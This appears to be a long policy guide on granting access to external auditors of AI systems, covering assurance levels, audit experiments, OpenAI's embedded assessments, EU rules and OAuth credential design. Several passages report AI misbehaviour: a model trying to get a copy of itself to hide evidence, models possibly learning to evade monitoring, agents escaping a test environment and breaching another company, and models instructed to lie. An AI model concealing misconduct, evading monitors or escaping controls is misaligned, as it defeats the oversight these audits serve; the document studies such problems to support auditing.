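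Some critics will never apply, or would not be admitted if they did. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for them, meaning a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows responsible disclosure practices. A developer can make that promise on its own website without waiting for a law. A programme could also require the admitted auditor to read outside researchers' findings and explain in its report how it responded to them.

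## Deciding how much access an audit question needs

Once a programme has admitted an auditor, it should base the auditor's access on the claim being audited. The auditor needs enough access to find out whether the claim is false. Any further access adds cost and risk without making the conclusion firmer.

If the hospital group claims that its assistant passes suspected heart attacks to a nurse as often in Spanish as in English, an auditor can check this by sending several thousand messages in each language through the channel patients use, without access to the model's internals. The group's claim about approving updates depends on records and staff, so an auditor might check it without querying the model at all.

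If the developer claims that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen even if every safeguard failed, the auditor needs a safeguards-off version, meaning one with its refusals or filters removed. The public version would refuse most of the auditor's questions, so the auditor would learn little from it about what the model knows.

Claims about what a model might be hiding need the most access. METR (2026) faced such a claim when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It thought ordinary testing before release could not rule that out, "as it requires deep access to internal systems".

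### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which tie an auditor's access to how confident a reader can be in the audit's conclusion. Each level adds to the access given at the level below. At the lowest level, the auditor works mainly through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The auditor also sees logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment.

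| Level | Duration | Main access | What it cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, with logits and written reasoning; safety filters on or off; company statements and a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
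| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety documents and decision records; interviews across several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
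| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and the last two dates depend on serious investment starting soon. The figures are for frontier developers, and a hospital would not spend $300,000 to check whether its booking assistant understands Spanish.

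Each level comes with an example conclusion. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor has repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one deployment. At AAL-3, the auditor can say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4, hardware checks and cryptographic logs show that the company has kept to limits on training its models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

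The four conclusions differ in subject as well as confidence. An AAL-1 auditor, however careful, could not report on secret training runs, because nothing the auditor sees at that level would reveal one. A programme should therefore decide on the claim first, then request the lowest level of access at which the evidence could contradict it. If the budget only covers AAL-1, the company should make a narrower claim.

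A high assurance level doesn't imply a good result, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues accept that work at AAL-1, the lowest level, would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards because it relies so heavily on the company's word. They include it because it is still better than self-assessment.

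Security engineers already use AAL for "authenticator assurance level", which grades how reliably a login proves who somebody is. A contract for auditor access is likely to cover logins too, so it should state which meaning of AAL applies.

### Three levels of access to the model

A second scheme, also from January 2026, grades only what the company provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time, which people tend to lump together. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

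At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access before release. This access includes versions from different points in training, a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company also supplies the system prompt (the standing instruction given to the model) and describes its safeguards. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

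AL2 adds grey-box tools, which let the evaluator see the probabilities behind each word of output, change how the model picks its words, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting misses. At AL3 the evaluator can also read and alter the model's internal activations, use their own training methods, and read the company's full internal test reports. This takes more than 20 business days and suits a model whose release depends on the result.

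The two schemes overlap, and the researchers Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both, but their level numbers do not correspond. Logits belong to AAL-1 in one scheme and count as grey-box access in the other. AL1 allows 20 business days, or about four weeks, which falls within AAL-1, but AL3 might take six weeks while AAL-3 lasts for years. The access levels also leave out staff interviews and the authority to follow a lead into another part of the company.

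An auditor could have AL3 access to one model for six weeks and still reach only an AAL-1 conclusion about the company, because the auditor would have to rely on the company's statements for everything outside that model. Charnock and colleagues also let a company mix levels, for example by giving deep access to the model but little information about its training data. An audit report should therefore list the access the auditor had, since "level 2" alone gives the reader almost no information.

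Charnock and colleagues think one kind of access can replace another to a small extent, but they do not regard the different kinds as true substitutes. Probabilities carry more information than single answers, so an evaluator who sees them needs fewer samples and less time. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, is very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

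### What extra access buys

Until recently, this argument relied mostly on examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure what audits need by running simulated audits that varied three resources together: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity was available.

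The simulated auditor is a small neural network called a probe. It receives whatever the auditor would see and learns to answer the audit question from labelled examples. Its access starts with the model's final output, then adds the raw score behind that output, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe stands in for computing capacity.

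Goyal and colleagues trained and scored a probe at every combination of the three resources, then drew level curves joining the combinations that give the same audit quality. Where a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource makes no difference.

**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The measure was the demographic parity gap:

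Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for a person *x*, *a* marks which of the two groups the person belongs to, and *E* means the average. If a hospital's triage model gave men an average urgency of 0.40 and women 0.33, the gap would be 0.07.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a wide gap and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied. The probe had 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

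This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two groups' average outputs, and the auditor already sees outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If an auditor splits n queries evenly between the groups and compares the averages, the standard error is about 2s/√n, where s is the spread of the outputs within each group. When s is 0.3, the standard error is 0.30 with four queries and 0.06 with a hundred. An auditor checking the hospital's assistant for this kind of bias should negotiate a high query limit before asking for anything else.

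**Substituted answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues picked an input close to the original that flipped the yes-or-no answer but left the model about equally confident. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

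The probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answer, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

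Access was decisive here, but those gains add up to an average of only about 0.7, though some combinations of resources did better. An auditor who sees every layer can still miss many of the swaps. The developer in the experiment also passed on the true activations for the swapped input, but a determined cheat could try to forge those too.

The third task was to detect lies told by real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model sometimes has a hidden instruction to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

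Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. On this task, then, adding one layer to 100 transcripts helped slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts. With both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe reached 0.98.

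The averages hide large differences between models. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Contrary to the general pattern, the probe on Mistral kept improving with access to deeper layers, and extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule that set access levels by testing one model could therefore give auditors too little access to another.

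The most worrying result was that average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, with all the data and full access, when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. On one kind, where a model under pressure changes the answer it would normally give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. For some kinds of lie, more access made the probe worse, probably because it fitted the peculiarities of the lies in its training set. Even with excellent access, an auditor using a lie detector could easily clear a model that lies in a way the detector was not trained on.

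Several features of the experiments limit what a programme can conclude from them. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers, and used invented data. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test set, so they make the probes look better than they typically were. A real auditor would also lack the researchers' answer key, which marked the lies in 3,000 transcripts. On the other hand, better methods might get more from the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what auditors could achieve.

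The experiments left out fine-tuning, documents and interviews, which much of an audit depends on. I would not use the figures to decide how much access an auditor needs to a frontier model.

The ranking of audit questions by the access they need is more useful than the numbers. An auditor needs many queries to answer questions about average outputs and access to the system's internals to answer questions about concealment.

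An earlier experiment with a language model suggests the same. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) set up an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team limited to API access failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison does not show which mattered more. One team's failure is also weak evidence that the task was impossible through an API.

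### Remote testing and embedding

Most outside testing of frontier models has been remote. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as offensive hacking, laboratory planning and deception. The testers apply their own methods to a model and report what they find. Remote testing works well for checking claims about what a model can do, but it doesn't show what happened during training or what the company's monitors caught when staff used the model internally.

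Going on site does not guarantee a thorough examination. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. There was more material than they had time to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

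In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

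**Apollo Research** has the clearest set of claims. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether models subvert their developers' intentions, through four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
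- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

A remote tester could make a reasonable try at checking the second claim. To check the first, Apollo needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The third requires logs of internal use, and the fourth requires access to the monitoring systems themselves. The agreement covers this kind of material, but OpenAI selects some of what Apollo sees. This is a particular problem for the third claim, because a single attempt in a log that OpenAI didn't share would make the claim false.

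OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. It also keeps a list of staff whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who knows about a problem may not want to describe it in front of their employer. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

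Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see a handful of models with unedited chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also review selected tests, many past transcripts and documents that set out the case for the models' safety. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices.

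OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it expects a deeper assessment in early 2027.

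METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). In October, METR had proposed that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

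Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will analyse models during training and help debug them. In January Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so this could be an important step. But helping a company fix its models is closer to consulting than to auditing, and ITPro notes that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish.

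On the AAL scale, Apollo's assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and in the kinds of records it covers. Transluce's pilot includes some AAL-2 material but on an AAL-1 timetable. Neither is close to AAL-3, where the auditor could examine anything and OpenAI would have no list of approved interviewees.

Critics have compared the agreements with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap for an audit of internal conduct, because staff often mention problems in messages long before anyone writes a report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen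 the relationships. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of the September pledge, though they plausibly satisfy the White House accord.

The embedding agreements give auditors access to records that remote testers have rarely seen, but not the access an employee has. For a claim about model behaviour, remote testing is still often the better choice, because several auditors can repeat it without working on the auditee's devices. Embedding is worthwhile when the evidence consists of training records, internal logs and what staff know.

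### What European rules require

OpenAI wrote its own terms, and it could refuse a request without breaking any law. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons and a deadline, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

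This power belongs to the Commission. An auditor under contract to a developer cannot use it when the developer refuses a request, but the Commission could later ask for the same thing.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code describes three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. In their reading, signatories should at least provide black-box access before release, along with chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. They infer part of this from a provision about monitoring after release, and accept that others may read the code differently. Best practice may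 not always be enough to comply.

The code is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Testers have often had much less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and eight days for SecureBio's biosecurity tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The code allows for exceptions, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. In a week, though, an evaluator can do little more than run existing tests, and rarely has time to build a new one or find out why an old one failed.

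The developer may keep changing the model during a longer test, so after 20 business days the evaluator's version could differ noticeably from the one that goes on sale.

### Secrets, theft and privacy

Companies have good reasons to limit access, the most serious of which is theft. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for example to plan a cyberattack. Even honest testers can cause harm if they lose control of a test. OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

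Auditors reply that they can examine a model's internals without having a copy of it. A company can let them read activations through an API while the weights stay on its own servers, or bring them into a secure room on site. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every action. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, may eventually allow deeper access. These measures protect well against theft of the weights, but they take staff time to set up, and a company close to a release may have little to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

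Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them. Someone who reads a developer's training methods may be working at a rival's office a few months later and could pass on an idea without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements help with deliberate leaks. To limit accidental ones, a programme can divide sensitive material among team members, so that few people see the whole method, and keep those people away from competitors for a time. Keeping them away would be expensive in such a small field.

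Secrecy is a weaker reason to limit auditors to black-box access, because querying a model also reveals secrets. Researchers have used ordinary API access to infer features of a model's design, extract parts of its training data and train cheaper imitations. A company that sells API access to the public has already accepted some of this risk. It can reasonably object to the risk an auditor adds, but that is smaller than the total.

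Privacy is a particular concern with logs. Real conversations with the hospital's assistant contain symptoms, names and appointments, and privacy law may restrict who can read them. An auditor checking whether the assistant treats Spanish speakers fairly needs each conversation's language, symptoms and outcome, but not the patient's name. The hospital could remove patients' identities while keeping the details the audit needs, or let the auditor run approved queries on the records without taking copies.

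A programme should ask a company that refuses access to name the risk it is concerned about and to offer other evidence that could still contradict the claim. For a fairness claim, the company could withhold the hidden layers but allow many more queries, and the auditor would lose very little. The same trade fails for a claim about substituted answers. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, a probe that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance with either 1 query or 1,400, so the claim goes unaudited if the company offers nothing else.

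## Writing the credential: scopes, limits, expiry and delegation

Once the auditor and the auditee agree on the access an audit needs, somebody has to turn the agreement into permissions that a computer can enforce. A badly written credential can spoil the audit even when both sides want it to succeed, for example by allowing only 60 runs of a test that needs 3,000.

Another invented deployer is a home insurer whose claims assistant talks to customers when they report a loss, such as a burst pipe or stolen bicycle. The insurer has told its regulator that, for each of 40 common types of loss, the assistant wrongly says the policy excludes the loss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. It has also said that a human handler approves every refusal before the customer receives it. An audit firm has three weeks to check both statements.

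### From audit plan to permissions

The auditor goes through the plan test by test and writes down what it must do, to which part of the system, how many times and until when. It has to hold many made-up conversations with the assistant to check the error rate, and read records of past refusals to check the approvals. Neither test involves changing the live system or looking inside the model, so the credential should not allow either.

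Security engineers call this least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, recommends it partly to limit the damage if someone steals a credential. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the guidance in January 2025.

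An auditee could also misuse the principle of minimum access to withhold access an auditor needs, although that minimum may be extensive. Auditors follow leads that nobody foresaw when planning the audit. If the insurer's records show 30 refusals with no approval, the auditor will want to see the messages around them, so the programme needs a quick way to add a permission during an audit.

A complete credential has eight parts. It identifies the holder, who should be one named person whose identity the programme has already checked, or software that such a person answers for. It gives the purpose by pointing to a test in the audit plan, so that a reviewer can later check whether a particular query related to that test. It lists the resources the holder may reach and the actions allowed on each. It sets limits, such as a number of runs or a range of dates, and an expiry time. It names the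 issuer, the organisation that granted the permission. It also states who can revoke the credential and how quickly.

The insurer must be able to revoke a stolen credential within minutes, but it could use the same power to stop an audit that was going badly. The terms should require the insurer to give a written reason whenever it revokes a credential, and to replace the credential promptly if the auditor did nothing wrong.

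Cloud computing services have used similar arrangements for years. Amazon Web Services, for example, has a ready-made policy named SecurityAudit, which lets the holder read a customer's security settings but not change them. The customer creates a role with this policy and names the audit firm's account as the one that may use it. The auditor then gets credentials that expire within hours, and the customer never hands over a password.

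A broader Amazon policy, ReadOnlyAccess, also lets the holder open many of the customer's stored files. Both policies are read-only, but an auditor with ReadOnlyAccess could copy thousands of policyholders' records. Read-only is an even weaker guarantee for an AI model, because asking it a question changes nothing on the server but can, with the safety filters off, produce instructions for a cyberattack.

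### How tokens, scopes and keys work

Most online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to control access by software. An authorisation server checks who is asking and issues an access token, a string of characters that the auditor's software sends with every request. A resource server, which holds the data or runs the model, checks the token before it responds. In the insurer's audit, the audit endpoint would be the resource server.

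In basic OAuth, a scope is a short label, such as "logs.read". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, explains that these labels work for simple requests, like reading someone's profile, but cannot express permission to pay 45 euros to a particular shop. An auditor would have the same problem, because "logs.read" doesn't specify which months of logs, how many, or whether they include customers' names.

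Their extension to OAuth replaces the label with a structured record. Each record has a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. Common fields list the locations (which servers), actions, kinds of data, privileges and the identifier of a specific resource. A company can add its own fields, so the insurer could define one for the maximum number of conversations.

A record grants every combination of the actions and data types it lists, which can be more than anyone intended. Suppose the auditor needs to change test settings and read usage logs. If one record lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "test settings" and "usage logs", the auditor can also alter the logs it is using as evidence. Writing a separate record for each data type avoids this.

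The authorisation server must refuse a record that contains a field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit produces an error instead of being silently dropped. The server must also reply with the permissions it granted, though it may omit some values. The auditor should keep both the request and the reply, because a difference between them may be a scope limitation that the report has to disclose.

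The server has no standard way to determine which of two records would allow more access, so when an auditor requests an extra permission, a person should check it against the audit plan.

Rich Authorization Requests also don't supply a vocabulary for AI audits. Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft extension to the standard, that software has no standard way to look up what a type of record means, so the parties have to agree on it separately. One developer could use "reasoning" for a model's full chain of thought and another for a summary of it. Until auditors and developers share a vocabulary, the contract should define every field.

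A written limit has no effect unless the endpoint enforces it. The security guidance from Lodderstedt and colleagues requires the resource server to check on every request that the token covers that server and, where the token restricts resources or actions, that it covers the ones requested. To enforce a limit on runs, the endpoint must also count runs across the whole audit, because an auditor could reset a per-token count by renewing the token.

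**Binding a token to a key.** An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who has it can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes a way to make a stolen token useless on its own. The auditor's computer generates a cryptographic key pair and keeps the private key secret. To request a token, it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to that public key.

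Every later request needs a freshly signed message containing the time, a unique number, the request's address and a fingerprint of the token. The endpoint refuses the request if the signature or any of these details is wrong, so someone who finds the token in an old log file can't use it.

This doesn't protect against an intruder who has taken over the auditor's computer, because they can make it sign new messages. It also doesn't prove who is at the keyboard, so the auditor still has to log in. Restricting each token to a single server gives further protection. Fett and colleagues report that many services have found this too cumbersome, but it should be manageable in an audit with one or two known endpoints.

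A company in a hurry might instead email the audit firm a single API key, which works like a password for software, for all its auditors to share. If six auditors share the key and one of them downloads 50,000 customer conversations, the logs show only that someone at the firm did it. When one auditor leaves, the company has to choose between cutting off the other five and letting the former auditor keep access. People also paste keys into scripts and documents, and many keys never expire.

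The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include audit checks on how a company manages its API keys and how it issues, rotates and revokes its tokens. A programme that gave its own auditors a shared key would do badly on those checks. For a two-day test of a public chatbot, though, the full set of controls may not be worth the effort, and a separate, expiring key for each auditor would be enough.

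### Choosing the scopes

A programme can prepare a set of scopes in advance and choose from them for each audit. The table below gives one scope for each main kind of access. Several of the risks listed come from Charnock and colleagues' review of access methods. The limits are starting points, and no standard requires them.

| Scope | Claim it serves | Risk it brings | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
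| Model versions | A particular version behaves as stated, or a fix worked | Reveals unreleased products | Named versions, frozen until the report is final |
| System prompt | The company gives the model the instructions it says it does | Reveals product design and helps attackers | Read only; no full copy in the report |
| Tools | The system acts only within its authority | A test pays out real money or emails real customers | A list of permitted tools, simulated where they affect people |
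| Retrieval data (documents the system looks up) | Answers rest on the right documents | Exposes personal or licensed material | A read-only copy from a fixed date |
| Filters on or off | Filters catch what they should, or the model is safe without them | Produces harmful output and shows how to evade the filters | Each filter by name; few people and few days with it off |
| Reasoning text | The model does not plan or conceal misconduct | Rivals could train a model on it | Full text for failures and a random sample of the rest |
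| Token probabilities | Rare outputs are as rare as stated | Can reveal the model's size and design | The few most likely words at each step; a cap on the total |
| Activations | The model is not concealing what it knows | Helps someone reconstruct parts of the model | Selected layers, analysed on the developer's servers |
| Fine-tuning | Dangerous abilities stay out of reach after more training | Creates a new and possibly dangerous model | A set number of training runs; agreed deletion date |
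| Usage logs | The system behaves as stated in real use | Exposes customers' private lives | A date range, without names; the auditor picks the sample |
| Documents | Staff followed the stated procedure | Exposes trade secrets and legal advice | Only files about the procedure; the most sensitive read on site |

Some of these combine two permissions. Seeing a filter's verdict on each message is much less dangerous than switching the filter off. An auditor who wants to know how often the insurer's filter blocks honest customers needs only the verdicts.

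Reading the system prompt can also change how an auditor interprets a test. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the ability or because its system prompt forbids it. An auditor who has not read the prompt may not be able to tell which.

Auditors need frozen versions because companies often update their systems. If the insurer rewrites its system prompt on the sixth day, the auditor has two small samples from two different assistants. The developer should also keep the frozen version available after the audit so another auditor can repeat the test.

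For documents too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise or analyse them for the auditor. This could work for finding which of 10,000 files mention a failed safety test. It would be risky for questions that depend on exact wording, unless the auditor could compare some of the summaries with the originals.

An audit at a higher AI Assurance Level will need more of these scopes, but one person will rarely need them all. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler, two-tier scheme. Generalist auditors get read-only access to governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators can examine model weights, red-teaming logs, tests of dangerous capabilities and evidence from security incidents,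 but only in a closed environment from which they can't export data.

Gomez and colleagues wrote the scheme for internal auditors, who report to the company's board. The scheme also allows a company to hire outsiders for this work, so it could apply to external auditors with little change. Its two tiers are easy to administer, and they prevent someone who needs only board minutes from getting access to the model's weights.

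But each tier is too broad to serve as a credential. An evaluator reading red-teaming logs doesn't need the weights, and an auditor checking release approvals seldom needs all the company's personnel records. Some tests also need evidence from both tiers. For example, checking whether a manager approved a model before staff began using it requires comparing a governance record with a technical log.

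The tiers would be more useful as upper limits on what a person could receive, with the scopes setting what they get for a particular test.

Gomez and colleagues also recommend limits on time and on the rate of queries for sensitive material. Their precedent is Apollo Research's rate-limited access to the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. A rate limit gives the company time to notice that someone is copying material, but someone who copies slowly could still collect all of it. A cap on the total amount would prevent that, and would interfere less with an honest auditor, provided it is larger than the sample the test needs.

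### Who can grant what

The insurer controls its system prompt, policy documents, tools, filters, conversation logs and approval records. The developer controls the model versions, any filters it runs and everything inside the model. Reasoning text and token probabilities could come from either company, but the insurer can share them only if the developer sends them and the contract allows sharing.

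The Cloud Security Alliance similarly makes the provider of an AI application responsible for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products and services it offers. The insurer alone therefore can't promise "full access to the AI system".

When the tests are separate, one credential from each company is enough. The conversation test is harder because the auditor queries the insurer's assistant, which then queries the developer's model, so the developer sees only a surge of strange messages from one of its customers.

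*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a server can exchange a token it has received for one that works at a second service. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the second service treats the caller as the party it represents. With delegation, the token can name both parties and show which is acting for the other.

Delegation is the better choice for an audit. If the developer can't tell the audit from the insurer's normal business, it might mistake thousands of odd conversations for abuse and suspend the account that real customers depend on. With delegation, the token names both the auditor and the insurer, so the developer can give the audit its own quota and keep its records separate. But a developer that can recognise audit traffic could also give it better treatment.

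In the exchange, the auditor would send its token to the insurer's server. The server would present that token to the developer's authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity, and request a narrower token that covers one version of the model. It would then use the new token to query the model and pass the assistant's reply back to the auditor, who would never hold a credential for the developer's systems.

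This only works if the developer has agreed to accept tokens from the insurer, and it will probably also take custom engineering. McGuinness writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across several types of token. The document is one engineer's draft and was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

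Cancelling a token doesn't automatically cancel a token obtained in exchange for it, because, as Jones and colleagues explain, the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. If the insurer cancels the auditor's token at noon, a token that its server obtained from the developer at 11:59 may go on working until it expires. The gap would hardly matter in their example, where the second token lasts one minute, but it would matter a great deal if the token lasted for the whole three weeks.

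Either company can block a test that depends on both. If the developer refuses to freeze a version, the auditor can still test the assistant, but can only report how it behaved with whatever model the developer supplied during the test.

### A complete credential for the insurer's assistant

The auditor first needs to know how many conversations to run. Suppose the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs enough conversations that a system failing exactly that often would get through without a failure no more than 5 per cent of the time:

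0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So the auditor needs 2,995 conversations with no failures. Since the insurer made its statement about each type of loss, the auditor has to repeat this for all 40 types, which takes 119,800 conversations, or 8.3 a minute over ten days of continuous testing.

Spreading 2,995 conversations across all 40 types would take far less testing, but it would test only the average failure rate. That average could be within the limit even if the assistant failed one type of customer far too often. If it wrongly refused 1 in 50 customers with burst pipes and made no other mistakes, its average failure rate would be 1 in 2,000, well within the limit.

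The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. The auditor would learn little about how the assistant handles other customers by sending the same message 2,995 times, so the policies, the details of the loss and the customers' writing style have to vary. A program can flag any reply that says the loss isn't covered, because each invented customer has a loss that the policy plainly covers. If that program missed 1 failure in 10, the auditor would need 3,328 conversations for each type.

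**The effect of a rate limit.** Suppose the production endpoint allows each customer account ten conversations an hour, which is enough for an ordinary customer. At that rate, 119,800 conversations would take 499 days. In the ten days available, the auditor could run 2,400, or 60 for each type of loss. Even if the assistant handled all 60 correctly, the auditor could conclude only that it fails less than about 1 time in 20 for that type.

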